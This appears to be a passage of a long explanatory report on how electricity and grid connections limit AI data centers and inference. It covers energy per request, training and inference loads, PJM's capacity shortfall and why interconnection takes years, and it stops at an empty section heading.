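# Electricity and grid access as a limit on AI inference, and who gains leverage from it

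## What an AI data center needs from the electricity system

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses many thousands of specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The companies behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use these chips to train models, which involves running vast amounts of data through them. They also use the chips for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of software. After a model's training ends, inference continues to use electricity for as long as people use the model.

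In many places a company can now build a data center faster than it can connect one to the grid. This could mean that electricity is the main limit on how much AI the world can run, and that whoever controls electricity will gain leverage over the companies that make AI. These are separate claims and need separate evidence.

### Power, energy and the size of a gigawatt

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts. A thousand watts make a kilowatt, a million make a megawatt (MW) and a billion make a gigawatt (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a one-kilowatt heater running for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. National statistics use terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. A site that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

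The distinction between power and energy matters because a grid stores very little electricity. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and the lines and transformers have to be large enough for the hour of highest demand in the year. AI can therefore use a small share of a country's annual energy and still strain a local grid. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI at only a few percent of America's annual electricity consumption, well below air conditioning at 12%. Yet a single xAI chip cluster in Memphis drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

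One gigawatt would supply a little over 800,000 average American households. Ostrovsky puts the average household's use at about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts. One gigawatt is also roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor and about a seventh of the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States.

The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on the model. The H100, designed by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024 and draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing and power behind AI, calculated in 2024 that the total is 1,700 watts per chip when servers, networking and cooling are included. At that rate, a gigawatt runs about 590,000 H100s. Newer chips draw more power and do much more work. According to EPRI, OpenAI planned to run 400,000 of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips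 on 1.2 GW at its site in Abilene, Texas, or 3,000 watts per chip. Because raw chip counts are misleading, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The gigawatt in "a one-gigawatt data center" may refer to IT power, which is the capacity the computing hardware needs, to the power of the whole facility, or to what the site actually draws. Whole-facility power includes cooling and electrical losses and is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power at peak. The actual draw is usually less than either. The electricity company Dominion reported that the data centers it serves, most of them built for ordinary computing, use 60% of their capacity on average. Experts who spoke to Epoch AI in 2024 put the general figure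 at 40–50%.

The largest AI data center by IT power in November 2026 was the site Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares it with the city of San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. The trend is clearer than any single figure. The record for the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

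### How much power AI uses worldwide

The usual estimate of AI data center capacity worldwide is 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI added up the maximum power of every AI chip sold by the five largest manufacturers, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for everything else in the building. The result is best read as a ceiling, because it assumes that all the chips run at full power at once and includes chips that customers had received but not yet plugged in. The multiplier is also uncertain. Elsewhere Epoch AI puts a data center's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips, which would lower the total to 24 GW. Four months earlier, EPRI, working with Epoch AI, had estimated AI capacity in the United States at 5 GW. Four months of growth and the capacity in other countries cannot together explain the difference, so these totals are rough.

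Later figures are less precise but suggest growth. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote of "tens of gigawatts". The market research firm Gartner expects data centers of all kinds to use 565 TWh in 2026, with 31% of it going to AI servers, as Tom's Hardware reported. That share averages about 20 GW before cooling, which is reasonably consistent with a rated capacity of 30 GW or more. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that consumption by all data centers will roughly double, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and that the AI-focused part will triple. In November 2026 the agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, much of which does not yet exist, according to Morales (2026) in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

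### From the power plant to the chip

A power plant's generator typically produces electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer, a device made of wire coils around an iron core, then raises the voltage to hundreds of thousands of volts to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. Power is voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the loss to a hundredth.

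Transmission lines carry high-voltage electricity across the region to a substation, where transformers and switches are used to lower the voltage and route the power. Local distribution networks then carry the electricity to houses and shops. A data center that draws several hundred megawatts is too big for those networks, so it usually connects to the transmission system through its own substation. On site, more transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts, and batteries and generators provide backup power if the supply fails. Power supplies in or near the server racks convert the grid's alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside each chip reduce the voltage to around one volt.

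AI puts unusual stress on the last part of this path. The IEA estimates that by 2027 a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. The load of AI servers can also swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, and operators are adding batteries to smooth it.

A data center can't run its chips without both enough generation and enough capacity in the lines and transformers that deliver the power. A region may have plenty of power plants but no line or transformer with room for another gigawatt, or it may have ample line capacity but too little generation. People call both situations a shortage of electricity, but they require different remedies from different parties.

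### Who runs the grid

In the United States, generating companies own power plants and sell the electricity they produce. Utilities deliver electricity to customers in their area, usually as monopolies with regulated prices. Dominion is the main utility in Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world. Utilities also own most of the power plants in some states, and buy from independent generators in others.

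A grid operator runs a region's transmission system. It keeps supply and demand in balance, manages the wholesale market where generators sell power, and studies whether the system can handle new connections. PJM does this for all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. Much of the Southeast has no independent operator, and large utilities such as Georgia Power and Duke Energy run their own transmission systems.

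Two layers of government regulate these companies. State commissions set the prices that utilities charge their customers and review the utilities' spending on plants and wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale sales and transmission between states. Texas is a partial exception because ERCOT's grid lies within one state and mostly outside FERC's authority. A very large data center can involve both layers, because it is a retail customer, which the state regulates, and it can require changes to an interstate transmission system, which FERC regulates. Several bodies can therefore delay a company's request for a gigawatt of power, and none can grant it alone.

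### Who does what on the AI side

Chip makers come first in the chain. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves make up much of the rest. Developers train frontier models and control their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

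Most of the chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also develop their own AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains. They rent the rest from hyperscalers and from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, nearly all of it on other companies' machines.

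The cloud company may in turn lease the land, building and grid connection from a separate site owner. A site's owner and user can even be competitors. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists its competitor Anthropic as the user. The last party is the host government, meaning whichever authorities have jurisdiction over the site, from the county that grants a building permit to the national government. "Host" on its own can refer to any party that provides the place and power where models run, so it helps to check which one a writer means.

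### The claim that electricity is the limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint on expanded U.S. computational capacity". It ranks chips second because the hyperscalers cannot get enough electricity to run the chips they already have. Data center builders care most about "speed-to-power", the time it takes a site to get electricity, and they will pay heavily to shorten it. In Memphis, xAI rented mobile gas generators because the grid would have taken too long, even though their electricity cost far more per unit than a large power plant's.

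CSIS attributes the shortage to the gap between the rated output of American power plants and their accredited capacity, the part of that output that grid operators count on at times of greatest need and use for planning. Rated output grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW, but the country has been closing coal plants and building wind and solar, which receive less credit. PJM credits a nuclear plant with 95% of its rating, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. When CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, a method it admits is rough, it found that accredited capacity had stayed flat since 2010 or perhaps fallen. If that is right, there is almost no spare capacity, and each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of accredited capacity in the same region.

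Epoch AI made an earlier version of the claim in 2024, when it examined what might stop the growth of AI training before 2030 and concluded that power would probably be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. That was a forecast about training, whereas CSIS wrote about the present and about American computing as a whole. The claim is also contested, including at Epoch AI, where four researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

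### Binding constraints and leverage

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the limit now, so that more of it, and only it, would raise output. For a data center the idea reduces to a short formula:

chips running = the smaller of (chips on hand) and (power available ÷ power per chip)

Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s and a 600 MW connection. At 1,700 watts each, it can run about 353,000 of them. Power is the limit, because more chips would sit idle, while another 100 MW would run 59,000 of the chips it already has. With a 1,000 MW connection, all 500,000 chips could run with 150 MW left over, and the limit would be chips. Whether power or chips limit a company therefore depends on the site and the date, and can differ between two sites it owns.

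Leverage is the ability to make another party pay, accept conditions or obey by threatening to withhold or delay something it needs. Even when that thing is scarce, the party making the threat must be free to carry it out, and the other party must lack a good outside option, meaning something else it can do if the deal fails. A utility in a region severely short of power may have little leverage if the law requires it to serve every customer at prices the state commission has set.

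Leverage can also exist where electricity is plentiful. A county board can stop a project next to an idle power plant by refusing a building permit. A landlord whose tenant has filled a building with servers can demand favorable terms when the lease expires, because moving the servers would take months and customers would notice. The landlord has little leverage if the tenant has a second site ready.

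## How inference becomes demand for electricity

The power that inference needs depends on how many requests people send and how much energy each one takes. A short chatbot answer takes about a third of a watt-hour, while a programming job given to an AI agent, which plans and carries out many steps on its own, can take several hundred times as much. Forecasting AI's power demand therefore depends largely on predicting what people will use AI for.

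### From a token to a megawatt

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. It processes the tokens of a prompt together, then generates its answer one token at a time. The chips must read the model's weights from memory again for each new token, so output takes more energy than input. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of inference energy. In one of them, the analyst Simon Couch estimates that a million output tokens take 1,950 Wh, or about 7 joules per token, and a million input tokens take 390 Wh, or about 1.4 joules per token.

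Chips use far less energy per token when they serve many people at once. With a technique called batching, one pass through the weights can produce the next token for dozens of separate conversations. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that a system running models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips became 3.2 times as efficient when the load rose from 1 to 16 requests per second. An agent working through its steps alone used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded system. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka, Choukse and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates that left out batching and other standard optimizations overstated the energy of a query by 4 to 20 times.

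AI chips use only part of the electricity that inference requires. Google measured the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot at 0.24 Wh, and according to Bahi the active AI chips used 58% of that. Idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods used another 10%, and the rest went to ordinary processors, memory, cooling and power conversion. The overhead factor, which is total energy divided by the energy the active chips used, is therefore 1.72. Cooling and power conversion alone add only about 9% on average at Google's data centers.

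These steps combine into one formula:

average power = requests per second × energy per request × overhead

If energy is measured in joules, the result is in watts, because a watt is one joule per second. The overhead term covers whatever the energy figure leaves out, and it equals 1 if the figure already includes the energy used by the servers and the building.

Short chats need relatively little power. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024, or about 11,600 per second. Bahi's reference value for a short answer is 0.34 Wh, or 1,224 joules, including servers and cooling. At that rate, short answers to every message would draw about 14 MW. Ten times as many messages would need about 140 MW, a fraction of the largest AI site's capacity.

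Suppose people delegate a billion tasks a day to agents. This volume is hypothetical, since the billion messages above were chats. At Bahi's reference value of 150 Wh (540,000 joules) per task, the same 11,600 requests per second would require 6.25 GW. His range of 60 to 290 Wh per task gives a total of 2.5 to 12 GW.

| One request | Energy in Wh (range) | Average power at a billion a day |
|---|---|---|
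| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 14 MW |
| One image | 1.2 (0.63–13) | 50 MW |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 (2.5–6.0) | 120 MW |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 200 MW |
| One short video | 124 (4.3–944) | 5.2 GW |
| One agent task | 150 (60–290) | 6.25 GW |

The energy values in the table come from Bahi, and the last column applies the formula to them. The short-chat value is the best supported. Five estimates for mainstream chatbots, made by different groups using different methods, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Ostrovsky gives a higher 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but he includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. The video and agent values are much less well supported, and the agent value comes from one person's records.

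A grid connection also has to be larger than the average draw. If data centers use 40–60% of their capacity on average, the billion chats need 24–35 MW of capacity and the billion agent tasks need 10–16 GW.

### Why reasoning and agents use more energy

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, mostly hidden from the user, before they answer. These steps add output tokens, and energy use rises roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens. *Where Does the Energy Go?* found that turning on extended thinking produced 21–75% more tokens per problem, while the energy per token changed by less than 1%. Very long chains also raise the energy per token by making batching less efficient. The chips hold a working record of each conversation in memory, and longer records leave room for fewer conversations at once. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that the extra tokens and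 less efficient batching together raise the energy of long reasoning and agentic queries more than tenfold.

An agent calls the model again after each step, such as opening a file or running a test, and each call includes everything that has happened so far. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analyzed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which used 3.2 billion tokens. That is nearly three million tokens per prompt, compared with about a thousand for an ordinary chat exchange.

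About 96% of those tokens were context that the model was re-reading. The chips store the results of earlier processing in a cache, so re-reading a token takes much less energy than processing a new one. Couch assumes it takes a tenth as much. Applied to Hausfather's mix of tokens, Couch's estimates give roughly 110 Wh per prompt for re-reading, 40 Wh for new input and 23 Wh for output. The total, about 170 Wh, is close to Hausfather's estimate of 150 Wh. The text a user sees accounts for 0.4% of the tokens and perhaps an eighth of the energy.

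The weak point in this calculation is the energy used for re-reading, which no AI company has disclosed. Hausfather let it vary from 1% to 25% of the energy used for new input, and his eight-week total ranged from 70 to 330 kWh depending on the method and assumptions. He is also an unusually heavy user, with a median session of about 600 Wh, compared with 41 Wh for Couch. His use is therefore a poor basis for forecasting demand from a billion people, but even the bottom of his range is more than a hundred times the energy of a chat.

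Energy use also depends on the choice of model and chip. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measured the energy chips used while models worked through a set of tests. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh. Ranking by token count would have put 18–24% of model pairs in the wrong order, so token counts are an unreliable way to compare models' energy use.

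### Who uses the computing power, and for how long

Because inference continues after training ends, it can eventually use more energy than the training run did. Suppose a training run draws 200 MW for 90 days, using 432 million kilowatt-hours. A service that draws a steady 50 MW passes that total within a year. The host's leverage also differs between the two. If the host cuts off inference, it interrupts a product that customers are using that day, unless the developer can move the work to another host. Cutting off a training run delays a future product.

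Developers keep training new models, however, and the final run for a named model is a small part of the work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* also counts experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and models that the company never releases as research and development. Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D spending on computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

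According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving more to R&D in 2024. Anthropic leaned further toward R&D. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from Anthropic's reported revenue and profit margin.

Figures for 2026 show total spending on computing more clearly than how it was split. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter and took in $11.6 billion in revenue, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. The research firm Sacra puts third-quarter spending at $9.9 billion and notes that this covers more than serving customers. The whole bill is therefore not the cost of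 inference, and the 2025 split may no longer hold.

Training's power use is arguably growing about as fast as inference's. OpenAI's total power rose from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW during 2025. If the yearly shares also held at the year-ends, R&D grew 1.6 to 3.2 times, from between 0.3 and 0.6 GW to about 0.95 GW, while inference grew more than 3.2 times and so gained share. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year.

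The boundary between research and inference is becoming less clear because researchers at AI companies now use agents for their own work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. The company may record this use as research in its accounts, but the electricity is used for inference.

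None of these figures covers the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. By its central estimates, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI together used about 2.5 times as much as OpenAI, which would put the combined share of all five at 35–53%. Much of the rest serves cloud customers and older products such as ad-selection systems. The split at two developers therefore can't establish that inference dominates AI's electricity use, though it may.

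### Efficiency against growth

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, a figure from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Over the period since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. The power needed to run the new chips therefore grows by

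2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year,

which means it doubles about every 14 months. The efficiency figure describes the rated performance of the best chips on the market, and a working fleet includes older ones. OpenAI offers a check. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025 its computing power grew about 17 times and its electrical capacity 9.5 times, so the computing it got from each watt improved by about a third a year. That is close to Epoch AI's trend, and the power still rose threefold each year.

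Software gains add to this. Google reported that the energy used by its median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. If chips also became 40% more efficient over that year, agent work per watt rose about 2.5 times.

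Whether such efficiency gains reduce electricity use depends on how many more tasks people run in response. If the energy per task halves, total use stays the same when the number of tasks doubles and rises by half when it triples. Economists call this response the rebound effect. When it is large enough to increase total use, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal.

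Hausfather sees the paradox in AI, because efficiency has improved for a decade while total energy use has kept rising. But AI use would have grown anyway as models became more capable, so the rising total alone does not show that cheaper computing caused it. The same problem affects figures from Vercel, a software company that uses Claude and offers it to its own customers. Token volume there rose 59% and spending rose 37%, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, so the average price per token fell by about 14%. If that small cut had caused all of the extra use, customers would be extraordinarily sensitive to price. Better models and new uses probably account for much of the increase.

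The size of the rebound matters less while computing is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that already has more requests than it can serve will use an efficiency gain to serve more of them. At a site with a fixed 100 MW connection, doubling the tokens per joule doubles the output and leaves the power draw at 100 MW. There is no reason to expect efficiency gains to free up power for the grid until demand slackens.

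### How the two loads differ for the grid

The chips in a training run repeatedly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them close together at one large site, connected by very fast links. The computing power of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI associates larger sites with the ability to train more capable models. Ostrovsky writes that a frontier training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest American power plant can produce.

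Inference doesn't have to run at one large site, because each copy of a model can answer requests independently and needs relatively few chips. Many large models can each fit on a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which draws about 130 kW based on the server power given for those chips in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In principle, a developer could spread 10 GW of inference over 200 sites of 50 MW each, choosing places where the grid has a little spare capacity. Large sites may still be cheaper to build and manage.

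Developers can also split training across sites, though this is harder than splitting inference. Epoch AI described how a 10 GW training run could work across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, which suggests that splitting a run is a fallback. The software for splitting inference still takes work to build. Forlini reports that Anthropic invested for years in its system for distributing jobs among several types of chips and several cloud providers.

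Distance from users matters little for most inference. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a data center 2,000 kilometers away adds about 20 milliseconds for the round trip, while a written answer takes seconds to generate. For an agent that calls the model a dozen times, the added delay is about a quarter of a second in a job that may last many minutes. Live speech and other applications that need an instant response are more sensitive to delay, so they benefit from a site close to a city. Training has no users waiting, so it can go wherever there is power.

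Training and inference also respond differently to an interruption. Developers regularly save the state of a training run, so they can resume from the last save after a stoppage, though they lose some work and a great deal of expensive chip time. An inference outage reaches customers immediately, but the operator can redirect requests if it has spare chips elsewhere, and it can postpone jobs that aren't urgent. It can also ration power within a site. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports a test that limited the power available to each chip during a reasoning workload. Output did not change with limits between 400 and 600 watts but dropped sharply at 300. This suggests that operators could cap the peak draw of some inference sites without customers noticing. The power saved could be less than a third, because the chips may not have been using the full 600 watts to begin with.

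A training run draws power day and night for weeks, though its load can swing sharply from second to second because thousands of chips calculate and exchange data in step. Chat follows people's waking hours, and the 10% of energy that Google's idle machines use goes partly to keeping capacity ready for busy hours. Agents can work overnight, customers on different continents are awake at different times, and a developer can give idle inference chips to its researchers in quiet hours. A grid operator may therefore see a nearly flat load from a site even when customer demand varies through the day.

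### Ord's argument about governance

Developers had long improved their models mainly by putting more computing into training. Reasoning models made it possible to improve results by using more computing each time someone used the model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the policy consequences of a shift toward inference depend on where the extra inference takes place. It may happen at deployment, when the model serves users, or inside the developer's training program, where the model's output helps to train its successor.

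He expected less need for enormous, power-hungry data centers, since developers can spread inference across many sites. He also expected the first human-level systems to have a smaller initial impact, because each would be expensive to run and the world could run fewer of them. Open or stolen weights would matter less, because anyone who obtained them would still need a great deal of computing to get the best results. Chips and electricity would then limit what people could do with a model long after it was trained.

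Ord's prediction about data centers has not come true so far. The largest sites have kept growing while reasoning models and agents have spread widely. This does not refute him, because his prediction assumed that deployment would take most of the growth, and training has kept growing too. He thought the effects of using more inference inside training were harder to predict. They could include a return to ever-larger training runs, in which case developers would still want the largest sites.

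His argument that running costs are becoming more important looks stronger. When an agent task takes hundreds of times as much energy as a chat, the number of agents a company can run depends directly on its chips and power. Electricity could therefore limit the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Ord's best-known conclusion is that inference scaling would undermine AI rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, because a model below the threshold could gain abilities from extra computing at the time of use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), governance researchers have since come to the position that training thresholds remain useful for deciding which models to examine first, but that regulators also need ways to monitor and control inference. Electricity records would be a crude tool for that purpose, because a meter can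 show that a site is drawing 100 MW but not whether the chips are training a model, answering homework questions or running a hundred thousand agents.

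## How a data center gets a grid connection and why it takes years

A company can build a large data center in 12 to 18 months (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*), but the grid connection often takes several years. Engineers first have to work out how hundreds of megawatts of extra demand would affect the surrounding grid, and then a utility has to order and install any equipment the grid needs to handle it.

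### One request, from application to power

A company planning a 300 MW data center in PJM's territory applies to the local utility, not to PJM. Transmission line owners receive these requests, and each has its own study process and requirements, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which reviews PJM's rules. The company describes the site, the size of the load and how quickly it will grow, and usually pays for the study. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, the main study requires a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. A detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances adds $200,000 to the deposit.

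The utility then adds the data center to a computer model of the grid. Engineers simulate the hours of highest demand and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another major piece of equipment fails. If so, they look for an upgrade, such as a bigger transformer, heavier wire on an existing line or a new line. PJM checks local upgrades only for harm to the wider grid. Some requests also need PJM's own three-phase study, and the applicant can drop out after each phase. PJM estimates that studying new power plants and transmission service for large users takes about two years (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026).

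The study produces a list of upgrades, a cost estimate and a date. The two sides then negotiate an agreement that sets how much power the utility will deliver, when delivery starts, and who pays if plans change. Utilities increasingly ask for upfront payments, exit fees and a fixed schedule for increasing the load (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). They want to avoid bearing the cost of a substation built for a customer that never arrives.

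Next the utility orders the equipment. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. That year the IEA estimated that the largest transformers could take up to four years to arrive and that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Once crews have built the substation, the utility tests the switches that isolate faults and turns on the power, often in stages. Some grid operators keep control over the site after that. SPP, for example, requires equipment that lets the transmission operator disconnect a large load remotely, and it normally limits changes in the load to 20 MW per minute.

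If the utility orders a transformer only after a two-year study, the wait is about

24 months of study + 30 months for the transformer = 54 months,

before any time for negotiation. A utility that orders early or holds spares can do better, and a site beside a substation with spare capacity may need no major upgrade. A site that needs a new line could wait six to ten years. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Dominion was telling large data centers in Northern Virginia to expect waits of up to seven years.

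### Three shortages with different remedies

People who say that a region has run out of power may mean any of three things.

| Shortage | What is missing | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | Plants that can run in the hours of greatest need | New plants and batteries, or lower demand in those hours |
| Transmission | Lines and transformers with room to serve the site | Upgrades, new lines, or a different site |
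| Process and equipment | Finished studies, transformers, construction crews | Faster studies, fewer speculative requests, more factories |

A new gas plant doesn't help a site if its substation has no spare capacity. A faster grid study helps only if the grid has spare capacity or can be upgraded quickly. Slow studies for new power plants can also cause a shortage of generating capacity a few years later. The median power plant waited 55 months to connect in 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026).

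The distinction helps explain why experts appear to disagree. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it to them. CSIS argues that the country has almost no spare accredited capacity. Both can be right because they are describing different hours. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time, but the same grid may have little to spare on a hot August evening, so much depends on whether a data center must have full power then.

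### Why the queue fills with projects that nobody will build

Power plants and large electricity users both wait to connect, and people often confuse well-known statistics about the two. Works in Progress reports that applicants withdrew 72% of connection requests made since 2000, and that the median agreement signed in 2023 came 34.2 months after the request. Both figures appear to describe power plants, so they are weak evidence about how long data centers wait or how many give up. PJM has no queue for large users. It relies on utilities to report the demand they expect, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

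In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT, the main Texas grid, were requesting a total of 143.5 GW, compared with the grid's record peak demand of 85.9 GW. By mid-2026, a headline in Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* put the Texas queue at 438 GW, which may include users other than data centers. That is five times the record peak and almost 15 times the usual estimate of the world's AI data center capacity at the end of 2025. Companies could not buy enough chips to fill more than a small part of it.

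The queue is long partly because applying costs little. A company that needs one 300 MW site can apply to five utilities and build wherever it gets the earliest date. The utilities then see 1.5 GW of demand, and four of the five studies are wasted. Other applicants have no customer yet and hope to sell a site with an approved connection. Longer waits encourage both practices, so companies apply earlier and in more places, which lengthens the waits further.

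Under a first-come, first-served rule, a speculative project can hold its place ahead of one that has land, money and chips. If it later withdraws, it can also delay the projects behind it and raise their costs. Suppose a substation has capacity for one more project. The first applicant uses that capacity, the second needs a $60 million upgrade, and the utility studies the third on the assumption that the second will pay for the upgrade. If the second withdraws, the utility has to redo the third applicant's study, and the third may face a large new bill. If the third then withdraws, the same can happen to the fourth. In an extreme case reported by Works in Progress, a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million in a restudy after it had started operating.

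Grid operators have already changed parts of this process. PJM now studies requests in groups on a "first-ready, first-served" basis, so applicants must show they are prepared to build. Grouping spreads the cost of a big upgrade and makes a single withdrawal less disruptive. Works in Progress notes that the backlog has kept growing despite such reforms, and it proposes auctioning places in a faster study. Bids would reveal which applicants were serious. An auction would also favor hyperscalers, which can outbid a factory or a small cloud company.

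Speculative requests distort forecasts as well as queues. The Chicago utility ComEd told PJM to expect 11 GW of added demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had expected a year earlier. If PJM includes too much of this demand in its forecast, customers pay for plants and lines they don't need, and if it includes too little, the region runs short of power. In September 2026 PJM began reviewing submissions from 12 utilities under stricter guidelines. Utilities had to ask customers whether they had made the same request elsewhere, and PJM expects near-term demand to be backed by a firm commitment, such as a construction contract.

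### Reserve margins and PJM's shortfall

Power plants break down and forecasts can be wrong, so grid operators plan for more capacity than they expect to need at the peak. This extra capacity, as a percentage of peak demand, is the reserve margin. PJM sets its target margin so that supply should fall short on only about one day in ten years. It buys most of the capacity at auction, measured in accredited megawatts.

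In the auction for the year from June 2027 to May 2028, PJM bought 134,478 MW. That gave it a reserve margin of 14.4%, against a target of 20%. The capacity it needed was therefore about

134,478 × 1.200 ÷ 1.144 ≈ 141,060 MW,

and it was about 6.6 GW short. PJM measures the margin in rated output and the auction in accredited output, but the calculation uses only the ratio between the two margins, so the difference in units cancels out.

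PJM credits gas plants with 78% of their capacity and solar with 13%, so filling the gap would take about 8.4 GW of new gas plants or 51 GW of solar panels. A 300 MW solar farm next to a 300 MW data center may supply a good deal of the data center's energy over a year, but under PJM's planning rules it would cover only 39 MW of the data center's demand.

The shortfall means that the risk of a shortage in 2027 is higher than PJM's planning standard allows. It does not mean that PJM expects blackouts, since its rated capacity still exceeds the forecast peak by 14.4%. By its own standard, PJM had no headroom, which is the demand a grid can add before it breaks a limit. The capacity it bought would have met the target only if peak demand were 4.7% lower than forecast. But in 2025 PJM forecast that its peak would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that,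 and a revision in January 2026 lowered the 2030 figure by less than 1 GW.

PJM has opened a fast-track review, approved by FERC in June 2026, for new power plants seeking a grid connection. It accepts up to ten requests a year, from plants of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*. Ten gas plants of the minimum size would add just under 2 GW of accredited capacity.

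### The case for connecting data centers that can cut their use

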